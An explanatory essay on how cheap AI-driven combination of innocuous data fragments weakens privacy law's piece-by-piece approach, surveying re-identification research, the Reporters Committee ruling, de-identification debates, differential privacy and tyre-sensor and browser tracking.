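# How AI combines harmless-looking data into surveillance, and what this does to privacy law

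## Why scattered facts were thought harmless

Combining facts about a person can reveal what none of the facts reveals alone. Detectives have always worked this way, but it used to take a lot of time. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work with little human help. They can read ordinary text, pick out the telling details and search the web for a match. This matters because much of privacy law judges a piece of data by what it reveals by itself.

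A woman might leave the following traces on an ordinary day. As she drives to work, the pressure sensors in her tyres broadcast an unencrypted pressure reading and a fixed identification number, according to IMDEA Networks' *Your car's tire sensors could be used to track you* (2026). At the office, her laptop sends the Wi-Fi router reports on how the radio signal is reaching it. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recognised individual people from this kind of report in *BFId*. At lunch she comments on a film forum under a made-up name, all in lower case, and mentions that the only cinema in her town has closed. On the way home she buys a gluten-free loaf and pays by card.

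Each of these traces is a fragment, a single piece of data that reveals little about anyone on its own. Someone who picks up the tyre signal learns only that a car with a certain number is nearby. The Wi-Fi report describes a radio channel. Many towns have lost their only cinema, and many people never use capitals. The loaf may be for a friend.

### The harmless-fragment assumption

Rules about privacy often rest on a view of fragments that their makers seldom spell out. Written as an argument, this harmless-fragment assumption runs as follows:

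1. Each fragment reveals little.
2. Combining fragments costs too much for anyone to do it to most people.
3. So rules may sort data by what each piece reveals alone.

The conclusion that scattered facts are harmless depends as much on the effort of combining them as on the triviality of each one. If combining them took no effort, the fact that a single tyre signal reveals nothing would not protect the driver, because anyone who wanted to know about the driver would collect more than one signal.

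Privacy law often judges information one piece at a time. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The word "identifiable" brings in some data that identifies a person only when combined with other data, though lawyers disagree about how much. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant for a search, meaning an intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for whatever they give to a company or another person, such as the card payment for a loaf of bread. Some American judges have responded with the mosaic theory, which holds that many observations can together amount to a search even if none of them would alone.

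The cost of surveillance did protect people. The law professor Harry Surden argued that physical and technological barriers work as "structural" privacy rights because they make some intrusions so expensive that hardly anyone attempts them, even when no law forbids them. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) found the same reasoning in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical."

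Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani estimated the cost. They divided an FBI agent's average pay and benefits, about $131,000 a year, by 2,600 working hours to get $50 an hour for one agent on foot. Following someone continuously without being noticed takes a team, which they assumed to be five agents, at $250 an hour. At that rate, 28 days of round-the-clock surveillance costs $168,000. Any police force would spend that much on very few people, so everyone else could rely on not being followed this way.

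AI threatens the premise about cost. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on online accounts that carry no real name. They used an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. They gave it a description of a person drawn from that person's posts and asked it to identify them. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to run, and the agent did in minutes what could take a dedicated human investigator hours. The team concluded that unmasking such accounts can no longer be assumed "too costly to execute broadly". In their view, the models' advantage is their much lower cost, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues.

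The price covers an attempt, which may fail. Most of the test profiles came from people who had openly linked their accounts to their real identities. The links were removed for the experiment, but Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are easier to find than most users who hide their names. Identifying an account's owner is also a different task from tailing a car, so the gap between a few dollars and $168,000 doesn't show how far the price of either task has fallen. Still, $4 would pay for only about five minutes of an investigator's time at $50 an hour.

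*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) makes a wider political claim. It explains why the AI company Anthropic, which Amodei runs, would not let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Amodei points out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He says powerful AI could assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The claim is notable because Anthropic sells the technology. But Amodei was describing a possibility during a contract dispute and did not measure how complete or accurate such pictures would be, whereas Lermen and colleagues ran an experiment on a much narrower task.

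If combining fragments now takes little effort, the argument no longer supports rules that sort data piece by piece. Those rules may still be right for other reasons, such as letting a police officer or a company know in advance how a piece of data will be treated. Combining fragments may also remain difficult in some cases, if low-effort attempts mostly fail against careful people or if separate companies keep the useful data to themselves. The assumption that each fragment is trivial could turn out to be weaker than the assumption about effort, if a single fragment sometimes reveals a lot by itself.

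### Collecting, combining, naming, inferring

People arguing about surveillance often confuse four activities, and can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. The driver from the earlier example can illustrate all four.

Collecting means getting hold of data, as when someone puts a radio receiver by the road and records the number her tyres broadcast. Data can be collected on a large scale with little else done to it. In *Can't Hide Your Stride*, Lizarribar, Scalingi and colleagues (2026) picked up signals from at least 20,000 cars, but their measurement study used data from only 12 verified ones.

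The owner of several receivers can combine every sighting of that tyre number into a timetable: past the roundabout at 7.40, into the office car park at 8.05, home by six. The timetable reveals far more than any one sighting, though it still doesn't include a name.

Naming, also called re-identification or deanonymization, means linking a record or account without a name to the person it belongs to. For example, a car spends every night outside the same house, and the land register lists the owner of the house. The land register is auxiliary data, the outside information used to match the nameless record to a person.

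Naming a person is easy when the data contains a direct identifier, such as a full name or passport number, which identifies them by itself. It is harder with weak identifiers ("quasi-identifiers" in the technical literature), which fit many people but narrow the possibilities. Lermen and colleagues made a similar distinction when they prepared their test profiles. They removed social media handles and the addresses of personal web pages, but kept employers, demographic details and interests, which they considered too broad to identify anyone alone.

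Attempts to identify people can also go wrong, and researchers measure their accuracy with two numbers. Precision is the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all targets that the attacker correctly identifies. If an attacker targets 100 anonymous accounts, names 50 and gets 45 right, precision is 90% and recall is 45%. The attacker can usually raise precision by not guessing when unsure, but this lowers recall. Precision also matters to the five people wrongly named, even though nobody learned anything true about them.

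Attribute inference means working out something about a person that they never disclosed. If a customer buys a gluten-free loaf every week, a shop might conclude that someone in the household has coeliac disease. The shop doesn't need a name to make this guess or to act on it, since it can send offers to a loyalty card without learning who carries it. The guess may also be wrong, for instance if the customer always buys the loaf for a friend.

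In practice, each activity produces information that the others can use. Lermen and colleagues describe deanonymization as building a profile of an unknown person and then matching it to a known one, so inferences about a person often come before identification. But a law that restricts one activity can leave the others unrestricted. A ban on roadside receivers would not affect the shop's records, and deleting names from those records would not stop the shop from guessing that someone is ill.

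### Public records and practical obscurity

Lermen and colleagues think that practical obscurity has gone. The term means the protection that information has when it is hard to find, collect or interpret, even if it is public. The phrase became established in American law through *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1989. The case was only about combining records, since the file already named the man it described and nobody was trying to infer anything from it.

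The file was an FBI "rap sheet", a summary of one person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments. The FBI held such sheets on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press requested the sheets of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records, with exceptions. One exception covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to constitute an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". According to a state crime commission, the family's company was a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures. The company had also allegedly won defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the sheets of three brothers after they died, but refused to release the fourth brother Charles's.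 According to the Reporters Committee, the lawsuit began in 1979 and took ten years.

Much of a rap sheet is already public, because arrests and convictions are public events and courts usually keep records of them. The appeals court therefore held that Charles Medico's privacy interest in such information was minimal at best. This reasoning relied on the harmless-fragment assumption that if each item is open to the public, the collection is too.

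The Supreme Court disagreed. In its opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. He argued that if the summaries were "freely available", the journalists would have had no reason to ask the FBI for one. He also noted that Congress had authorised the release of rap sheets only to particular recipients, such as banks and licensing officials, and that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even where the individual events were on public record. Stevens inferred from the federal restrictions that a compilation can affect privacy in a way that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

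Stevens adopted the phrase "practical obscurity" from the government. He also set a general rule that releasing a private citizen's law enforcement records to an outsider is an unwarranted invasion of privacy whenever the request would reveal nothing official about a government agency. No justice dissented from the outcome, but Harry Blackmun, joined by William Brennan, thought the rule too broad. He argued that a candidate for Congress could hardly complain if the FBI disclosed the candidate's five-year-old conviction for tax fraud. The standard soon spread beyond rap sheets. In *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), a guide for federal agencies, the U.S. Department of Justice said the standard should govern every question under the Act about personal information that was already public somewhere.

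The decision is narrower than its language suggests. It interprets the word "privacy" in one statute, and a footnote separates that question from whether the Constitution protects the same interest. It also protected Medico only from disclosure to the public. The FBI, which had compiled the file, kept it and could go on sharing it with the recipients Congress had approved.

Journalists and advocates of open government have objected to the idea. Davis (2001), in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, complained that, taken literally, it makes public documents private merely because they are hard to locate. After examining more than 60 lower-court opinions that relied on the case, he concluded that it had sharply limited what the public could obtain under FOIA. He also repeated a scenario from Harry Hammitt, a specialist in the Act, in which a news organisation sends reporters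 to courthouses and police stations around the country, copies the criminal records, and builds a database searchable by name. Because every record is public, the database does not legally invade anyone's privacy, which raises the question of why the same compilation should become private when the government makes it.

In 1989, scattered records seemed harmless partly because hardly any newsroom could afford to compile them. That reason gets weaker as searching gets cheaper, and there is no obvious replacement for it in Justice Stevens's reasoning. He found a privacy interest in the compilation because the scattered records were not freely available. Once software can gather them for a few dollars, a court following the same logic could decide that they are freely available and that the privacy interest is gone. Some scholars therefore want a legal right to obscurity that doesn't depend on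 how much work a search takes.

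## How a few weak facts single out one person

The FBI's file on Charles Medico had his name on it, but most fragments of data don't include a name. A birthday, a job or a film rating fits thousands of people, so to identify the person it came from, someone has to combine several such facts until few candidates remain. The arithmetic behind this is much older than language models. It explains why four ordinary facts can be enough to find someone in a large city, and why they often narrowly fail to.

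### Counting in bits

Identifying information is usually measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of people a description could fit. If a fraction p of the population shares a fact, learning that fact gives log₂(1/p) bits. About half of all people are women, so learning that someone is a woman gives one bit, while a fact that fits one person in 1,024 gives ten. Eight billion is slightly less than 2³³, so about 33 bits single out one person among everyone alive.

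A smaller population needs fewer bits. In a city of one million people, 20 will do. Suppose that an anonymous forum user in such a city has let slip four things:

| Fact | Residents who share it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Day of birth, without the year | 1 in 365 | 8.5 |
| Occupation (dock worker) | 1 in 64 | 6 |
| District (the harbour) | 1 in 32 | 5 |
| All four together | 1 in about 1.5 million | 20.5 |

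Dividing a million residents by 1.5 million gives about 0.7 other people who would match by chance, on average. So 20.5 bits don't guarantee a single match, even though the city nominally needs only 20. The chance that nobody else fits is about 51%.

Adding the bits is correct only if the facts are independent, and these probably aren't, because dock workers tend to live near the docks. Suppose one dock worker in eight lives in the harbour district, compared with one resident in 32 overall. For an investigator who already knows the occupation, the district then adds three bits instead of five. The total falls to 18.5 bits, about 2.7 other people match by chance, and the probability that nobody else fits drops to 7%. Facts that rarely occur together have the opposite effect. If one resident in 32 lives in a wealthy suburb but only one dock worker in 256 does, the suburb adds eight bits for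 a dock worker instead of five.

### Noisy clues and clues that repeat each other

People on forums seldom state facts as they would on a form. Someone who writes "still recovering from my birthday" has given a clue to the date, but the party may have been on another day. An investigator can weigh such a clue with a likelihood ratio: the probability of the clue if a given candidate wrote the posts, divided by its probability if someone else did. The logarithms of these ratios add up in the same way as bits:

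log₂(odds after the clues) = log₂(odds before) + the sum of log₂(likelihood ratio) over all clues

Suppose that guesses from birthday remarks are right 80% of the time. For a candidate whose birthday falls on the guessed day, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 1/365, or 292, which is worth 8.2 bits. That is hardly less than the 8.5 bits of a certain date. For a candidate with any other birthday, the ratio is about 0.2, or −2.3 bits. A wrong birthday therefore counts against a candidate without ruling them out, and strong clues elsewhere can outweigh it. (When a clue is certain, the top of the ratio is 1 and the bottom is p, which gives back the bits in the table.)

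In a city of one million, each candidate starts at odds of one to 999,999, or about −20 bits. A candidate is more likely than not to be the writer once the total rises above zero. The four facts, if certain and independent, bring a matching candidate to about +0.5 bits. If the birthday is instead a guess of the kind just described, and the occupation is a guess that is right half the time, the clues add only 19.2 bits, which leaves the candidate slightly below zero.

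The main mistake is to count overlapping clues as if they were independent, which can make an investigator very confident about the wrong person. The forum user might complain about the ferry, recommend a stall at the fish market and mention the foghorn. Each remark suggests the harbour district and might be worth five bits on its own. Adding them gives 15 bits, which multiplies the odds by more than 32,000. But together the remarks may show only that the user lives by the harbour, which justifies multiplying the odds by 32. To avoid this mistake, the investigator has to work out each clue's ratio on the assumption that the earlier clues are already known.

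### Birth dates, films and phones

The best-known figure in this field is that 87% of Americans are unique by ZIP code (the American postcode), date of birth and sex. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney (2000), reports it. She had no list of individuals to check, so she used 1990 census totals for 29,343 ZIP codes. She split the residents of each into eight age bands and compared the size of each band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 4,380 combinations (two sexes, 365 days, six years). If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if it had more, she counted none. This gave 216 million of 248 million people. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53%, and with the county 18%.

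The counting rule overestimates how many people are unique. If 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37% have a combination to themselves. The rule also misses unique people in crowded bands, but counting them would add at most about five percentage points.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got a lower figure than Sweeney. He took the number of men and women of each age in each ZIP code from the 2000 census and assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. If n people share a sex, a birth year and a ZIP code, the probability that a given one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is (364/365)^(n − 1). By this method, 63% of Americans had a unique combination of sex, ZIP code and date of birth in 2000, and 61% did in 1990. Golle couldn't explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's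 method, but her counting rule probably accounts for much of it.

Golle also found that far fewer people are unique when their birth dates are less precise. With only the month and year of birth, the share falls from 63% to 4.2%, and with only the year it falls to 0.2%. But people who aren't unique may still share their details with only a few others. County, sex and full birth date make 14.8% of Americans unique, but put 43.6% in a group of five or fewer. Golle suggests that anyone willing to lie on a form could claim to be a 21-year-old man from Camp Pendleton, California, where 4,099 other men would fit that description.

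A bit count alone is not enough to determine how many people a set of facts singles out. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* (Cook), ZIP code, sex and birth date add up to 29.7 bits, and singling out one person in the American population takes a little over 28. Cook warns that the sum relies on several assumptions of independence. Even if every combination were equally common, a surplus of 1.5 bits would leave about 30% of people sharing their combination with someone else.

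Sweeney and Golle both assumed that an attacker works from a short, known list of weak identifiers. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov dropped that assumption. Netflix, then a film rental service, had published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names so that contestants could build better recommendation software. No column in such data looks like an identifier. There are thousands of films, each subscriber has rated only a small fraction of them, and any given film has usually been rated by hundreds of others. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, assumed that the attacker knows a few films a person has seen, with rough ratings and dates, perhaps from a conversation or a public review. Their method has three steps:

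1. Score every published record by how well it fits the clues. A film counts as a fit if both the rating and the date are within a set margin.
2. Decide whether the best score is good enough, and if it isn't, answer that the person is not in the data. Netflix had published only about one subscriber in eight, so an attacker who always named the best match would often be wrong.
3. Output the record with the highest score, or a list of candidates with a probability for each.

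In the simplest version, each record is scored by its worst-fitting clue, so one mistake by the attacker rules out the right person. This is a problem because real clues contain mistakes. Lermen and colleagues describe the attack on the Netflix data as scoring each record by a weighted similarity across all the films, with the attacker making a guess only if the best score passed a threshold.

Narayanan and Shmatikov could identify Netflix subscribers from a few ratings because people's tastes hardly overlap beyond the popular titles. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the data was similar. A film that half of all subscribers have rated gives one bit of identifying information, but a film that one in a thousand has rated gives about ten, and most people have rated a few obscure films. Between two and eight ratings were enough, even when the dates were up to 14 days off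 and some ratings were completely wrong. Using reviews on the Internet Movie Database, a public website, the researchers found the Netflix records of known users, which also revealed their apparent political preferences. Such data is hard to protect by adding noise, because the method tolerates noise just as it tolerates the attacker's own mistakes, and enough noise to defeat it would spoil the ratings for the contest.

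It takes even fewer facts to single out a person in location data. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of people. An American court later relied on this line of research.

The percentage varies from one dataset to another. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone users in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75% of users, and further points never raised the share much above that. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60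 million, although some scholars had argued that such results would disappear in larger datasets, where there are more people to be confused with. The 93% comes from a model, however, and the minimum they could prove was only 22% with four points and 87% with five.

### What happens in a larger crowd

Other methods fail much sooner as the population grows. To predict when, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, modelled "correctness", the average chance that an attacker picks the right person. If four people share a description, the attacker has a one in four chance of picking the right one. They describe how correctness falls with population size using two numbers. Entropy is the average number of bits that the attacker's information provides, and tail complexity measures how unevenly people are spread over the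 possible descriptions.

The second number matters because an average of 40 bits can include many people with rare descriptions, which carry far more than 40 bits, and a large minority who share a few common ones, which carry far less. For a world population of 7.53 billion, information averaging 40 bits gives a correctness of 99% if the tail is light and 45% if it is heavy. The popular rule that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth assumes that all descriptions are equally common, which they rarely are.

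To use the scaling law, a researcher measures how often a method identifies people correctly in small groups, fits the law's two numbers to those results and extends the curve to larger groups. If a method identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the law predicts about 21% in a group of 10,000. Rocher and colleagues tested the law on 476 such curves. When they predicted correctness in a group ten times larger than the one measured, the typical error was about five percentage points for methods that match fixed facts such as demographics, and ten for machine-learning methods that recognise faces, movements or writing style.

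The researchers also extended the curves to predict accuracy at world scale. Google's FaceNet software would pick the right person from a single photograph 62% of the time among 7.53 billion faces. Technical settings that a web browser reveals would identify four billion devices with 75% accuracy. But recognising authors by their writing style would get much worse with more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. The face data, however, covered only one million people, so the worldwide figure extends the curve more than 7,000-fold. When the team tested the law over a thousandfold range, its typical error for machine-learning methods was 23 percentage points. The writing-style forecast is based on one program tested on 500 authors, and language models can use what people write about as well as their style.

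### Being unique and being named

Nearly all of these studies measured whether a person is unique, which is not nearly enough to name them. To do that, an attacker also needs auxiliary data that includes the person and records the same facts accurately and in the same form. If people are missing from that data, the attacker can't rule out that one of them also fits.

Sweeney later ran a test in which these obstacles were real, using the Personal Genome Project, which publishes volunteers' DNA and health details. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) summarises the results. Of the 1,130 profiles her team examined, about 579 included a ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team used voter rolls and other public records to put names to 241 of these, or 42%, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames. The test therefore had 97% precision and about 40%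 recall, meaning that the team correctly named about 40% of the people whose profiles included all three facts.

An earlier case did more to shape American policy. In May 1996, William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital. A state insurance commission had given researchers the hospital records of state employees, with the names removed. Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid twenty dollars for the list of voters in Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six people on the list shared his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three in his ZIP code. She matched him to a hospital record and sent it to his office.

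In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, argued that the match was much less certain than people assumed. The voter list held 54,805 voters when Cambridge had about 99,000 residents, so a man missing from the list could have shared Weld's birthday. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code, which gives a 62% chance that none of the others had the same birthday. Allowing for uncertainty in that count, Barth-Jones put the chance that the match was right at 62% to 66%. He thinks Weld was actually identified through news reports, which had given the hospital, the date, the tests and the diagnosis, so anyone could have recognised the record without a voter list.

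Barth-Jones is right that the voter list could not prove the match, but his percentage is too low. The list had already ruled out every other registered man, so only an unregistered man could make the match wrong. About 35% of adults in Cambridge were missing from the list. If the same was true of the 174 men, the chance that no other man shared Weld's birthday was about 85%. Even if another man did, the hospital record could still have been Weld's.

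The wider argument, which Barth-Jones calls the "myth of the perfect population register", is that attackers never have a complete list of the population. Companies and statisticians have used a similar argument to defend releasing partial data, because a person who seems to match can always say that the record belongs to someone else. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, replied that an attacker can calculate how plausible this denial is. If a fraction p of people fit a description in a population of n, a person who fits it is unique with probability (1 − p) to the power n − 1. The chance that a match is right is somewhat higher:

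(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

The formulas differ because an attacker choosing between two matching people is right half the time. If the four facts about the dock worker were independent, the formulas would give 51% and 73%.

It is hard to estimate p for a combination of facts that may appear only once in the data. Rocher and colleagues estimated how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated, then combined these estimates in a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, which accounts for overlaps like the one between docks and harbour. They tested it on 210 datasets, sometimes training it on 1% of the records or less. On average, under 7% of the people it rated as more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique.

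The model gave a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that the match was right. Adding the fact that he had five children would have raised the second figure to 99.8%. The paper's most quoted result is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans, though the detailed analysis concerns people in Massachusetts. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes and that both sources record them in the same way, so it answers the objection about missing people better than the one about errors. Few strangers know 15 such facts about a person, but a data broker may. The paper mentions a dataset that Experian sold, with 248 attributes for each of 120 million American households.

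### The dispute over de-identification

De-identification means removing or blurring identifying details before sharing data. Its defenders draw their best evidence from American health records. Since 2003, organisations that share these records have been able to follow a "Safe Harbor" standard under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The standard lets them include the year of birth but not the full date. They can also include the first three digits of the ZIP code, but no more, if the area those digits cover has more than 20,000 people. Barth-Jones calculated that these rules would have hidden Weld among more than 7,000 men of his age.

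He cites several estimates of the risk that remains. Sweeney herself told a federal advisory committee in 2007 that birth year, sex and a three-digit ZIP code could identify 0.04% of people in Safe Harbor data. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin put the share at risk between 0.01% and 0.25%, depending on the state. The most realistic test came from a federal health office in 2011. Its team took about 15,000 de-identified hospital records of Hispanic patients, paid for access to a commercial database, and tried to find the patients in it. The hospital system checked the suspected matches and found that only two were right.

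Defenders of de-identified data also stress what society would lose if its use were restricted. Barth-Jones calls de-identified records the "workhorse" of medical research and says few people, if any, are known to have been harmed by a verified re-identification. The law professor Jane Yakowitz made the case at length in *Tragedy of the Data Commons*. Technology Policy Institute's *Little Risk of Re-Identification through Health Data* summarises a paper she wrote with Barth-Jones on a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription data. They warned that the result would be "nothing short of disastrous" for health care improvements and medical research.

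In 2014, Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, and Daniel Castro published a report with the subtitle *De-Identification Does Work*. Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, answered that there is no evidence that it works "either in theory or in practice". CITP's *No silver bullet*, a summary on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, also calls attempts to quantify how well de-identification works "unscientific". Castro replied within days in ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014), likening Narayanan and Felten to Lord Kelvin, the physicist who declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, protested that no one, including Cavoukian and Castro, had called de-identification a silver bullet.

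Narayanan and Felten's claim about practice goes too far. The 2011 test is evidence that a short demographic record, properly blurred, can withstand an attacker who has bought a good database, but it tested only one team using one source. Another attacker might know something that the team did not, such as a patient's diagnosis from a newspaper. Barth-Jones's own account of Weld describes such a case. The Safe Harbor figures also don't apply to film ratings or phone traces, where almost any entry can serve as a weak identifier and there is no short list of columns to blur.

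The estimates also become outdated. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, point out that nobody can take data back after publishing it, while attackers' techniques and auxiliary data keep improving. In 2012, Barth-Jones could argue that re-identification was expensive, slow and required serious mathematical skill. This repeats the harmless-fragment assumption, which looks weaker now that Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, and others have tested agents that do the searching themselves.

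### Hiding in a group and hiding in noise

Sweeney's work on linking records led to a standard called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of weak identifiers in it belongs to at least k records. The publisher achieves this by making details coarser, such as replacing birth dates with birth years, or by deleting unusual records. With k set to 8, an attacker who knows all of a person's weak identifiers still needs three more bits of information to pick out their record. By Golle's figures, if a form asks only for sex, ZIP code and year of birth rather than the full date, 90% of Americans under 50 share their answers with a group of at least 40.

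A group doesn't protect its members if all eight records in it list the same illness, because the attacker learns the illness without knowing which record is the right one. The publisher also has to decide in advance which columns an attacker might know. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that this is impossible for ratings or purchases, because one person may mention publicly what another keeps secret. Making records with thousands of mostly empty columns match in groups of eight would also erase most of the information in them. Barth-Jones, who is on the other side of the debate, complains that k-anonymity can distort even ordinary medical data, often without researchers noticing.

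Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a published result can reveal about any one person's record, whatever else the attacker knows. A procedure for producing results is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. The publisher chooses the number ε, and e is about 2.718. With ε equal to 1, one published result can change an attacker's odds about any person's record by at most a factor of e, or about 1.44 bits.

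Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise. A health agency might count 412 people with coeliac disease in a district and publish 410. One person's presence changes the true count by at most one, and noise of about that size hides the change while barely affecting the statistic. The protection weakens with each published result because the caps add up. Twenty such results could together reveal almost 29 bits about someone, so the agency has to limit the total.

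Differential privacy works best for statistics about thousands of people, because such a statistic hardly depends on any one of them. A single medical record depends entirely on the patient. To satisfy the definition with a small ε, the published record would have to look almost the same whoever the patient was, which would make it useless to a doctor. People can randomise their own survey answers, for example by letting a coin toss decide whether to answer truthfully, but those answers are informative only when someone adds up thousands of them. This doesn't work for a forum comment, because readers need to see each comment as its author wrote it.

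## Signals that devices, cars and bodies give off

Forum users choose what they write, but hardly anyone chooses, or even notices, the signals that their phones, cars and bodies give off all day. Someone who records these signals can recognise the same device, vehicle or body later, but needs another source to put a name to it. For a browser, that source can be a login; for a car, a number plate or home address; and for a body, an earlier occasion when the observer knew who was walking by. The methods also differ widely in how much they depend on AI, since following a car takes only a list of numbers and times, while recognising a body takes a neural network.

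### Cars

Tyre-pressure sensors became compulsory in new American cars after a scandal over failing Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles. Running a wire into a spinning wheel is hard, so each sensor sends its readings by radio. Manufacturers gave every sensor a permanent number, which the car's computer stores when a mechanic fits the sensor, so that the computer can ignore signals from neighbouring cars. They did not encrypt the messages.

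*Security and Privacy Vulnerabilities of In-Car Wireless Networks* (Rouf, Miller and colleagues, 2010) explained why tyre-pressure sensors had attracted so little attention. Their signal was weak, the car's metal body seemed likely to block it, and tyre pressure looked "relatively innocuous", which again assumes that a fragment of data is harmless. But the team picked up the signal from 40 metres away. A car's four sensor ID numbers, taken together, also turned out to be distinctive. The shorter kind of ID has about 268 million possible values, fewer than there are tyres on American cars, so two cars may share one ID. However, if the IDs are spread evenly, there would have to be more than a quadrillion cars before the chance that any two shared all four reached 1%.

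Mass tracking still looked too expensive. Each sensor transmitted about once a minute, and the basic receiver covered only about nine metres of road. To be sure of detecting every car that passed at 60 km/h, an observer would have needed 110 receivers along a kilometre of road. Rouf and colleagues' equipment cost $1,500 per receiver, so the full set would have cost $165,000.

Lizarribar and colleagues showed in March 2026 that an observer can learn a lot without detecting every car. They placed five receivers, costing about $100 each, in buildings overlooking roads and car parks in one neighbourhood. In ten weeks the receivers collected over six million messages from about 20,000 cars, at an equipment cost of about 2.5 cents per car.

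The method works because people drive the same routes repeatedly. A car travelling at 50 km/h stays within 50 metres of a roadside receiver for about seven seconds. A sensor that transmits once a minute has about a one in eight chance of doing so in that time. If the car has four such sensors, the receiver has roughly a 40% chance of picking up at least one. A driver who passes once may well go undetected, but a commuter who passes twice a day will be detected on about two working days in three. Parked cars can be even easier to record. The Autopian's *The Signals From Your Car's Tire Pressure Sensors Could Probably Be Used* quotes the researchers' finding that Toyota's sensors tend to transmit continuously, while Renault's transmit only when the wheels move.

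A receiver may miss the signals from some of a car's wheels, so the researchers worked out which four sensor numbers belonged to the same car. According to Hackread's *Car Tyre Sensors Can Be Used to Track Drivers Without Their Knowledge*, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either. Once an observer has linked the four numbers, a signal from any one wheel is enough to log the car, and neither step requires machine learning.

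The resulting timetables showed one car arriving at a workplace at 8 a.m. and leaving at 5 p.m., but never appearing on Fridays, so the researchers concluded that its driver worked from home that day. Another driver left at the usual time and passed again later in the evening, which they attributed to a nearby university course. The pressure readings can also suggest a vehicle's type and whether it is carrying a heavy load.

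The researchers measured the times but guessed at the explanations. As The Autopian points out, they didn't know who the volunteers were or what they did. The study had only 12 verified cars, so it doesn't establish how accurately the method would work on the other 20,000.

An observer could identify a car's owner by pairing the receiver with a camera that photographs number plates. Someone who knows where a driver lives could also record the sensors' numbers outside the house and then look for them elsewhere. The Autopian doubts that many people would bother, because burglars have easier ways to find out when a house is empty, and governments and companies already have roadside cameras. The argument about burglars is good, but a radio receiver works from behind a wall, while a camera needs a clear view of the plate and is therefore usually visible to drivers. Drivers also can't switch their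 sensors off.

### Browsers and Bluetooth radios

Websites can recognise a browser without any permanent number. A browser reveals its version, language, time zone and screen size, and a site can also test which fonts it has and how it draws graphics. Each of these is a weak identifier, but together they form a browser fingerprint. Deleting cookies, the small files that sites store to recognise returning visitors, doesn't change the fingerprint. A tracker can match fingerprints without AI by comparing these settings. Rocher and colleagues' worldwide forecast for browsers was about such fingerprints. A fingerprint changes when the user updates the browser or plugs in a new screen, and the tracker then has to link the new fingerprint to the old one. It can add the user's name when the user logs in or types an email address.

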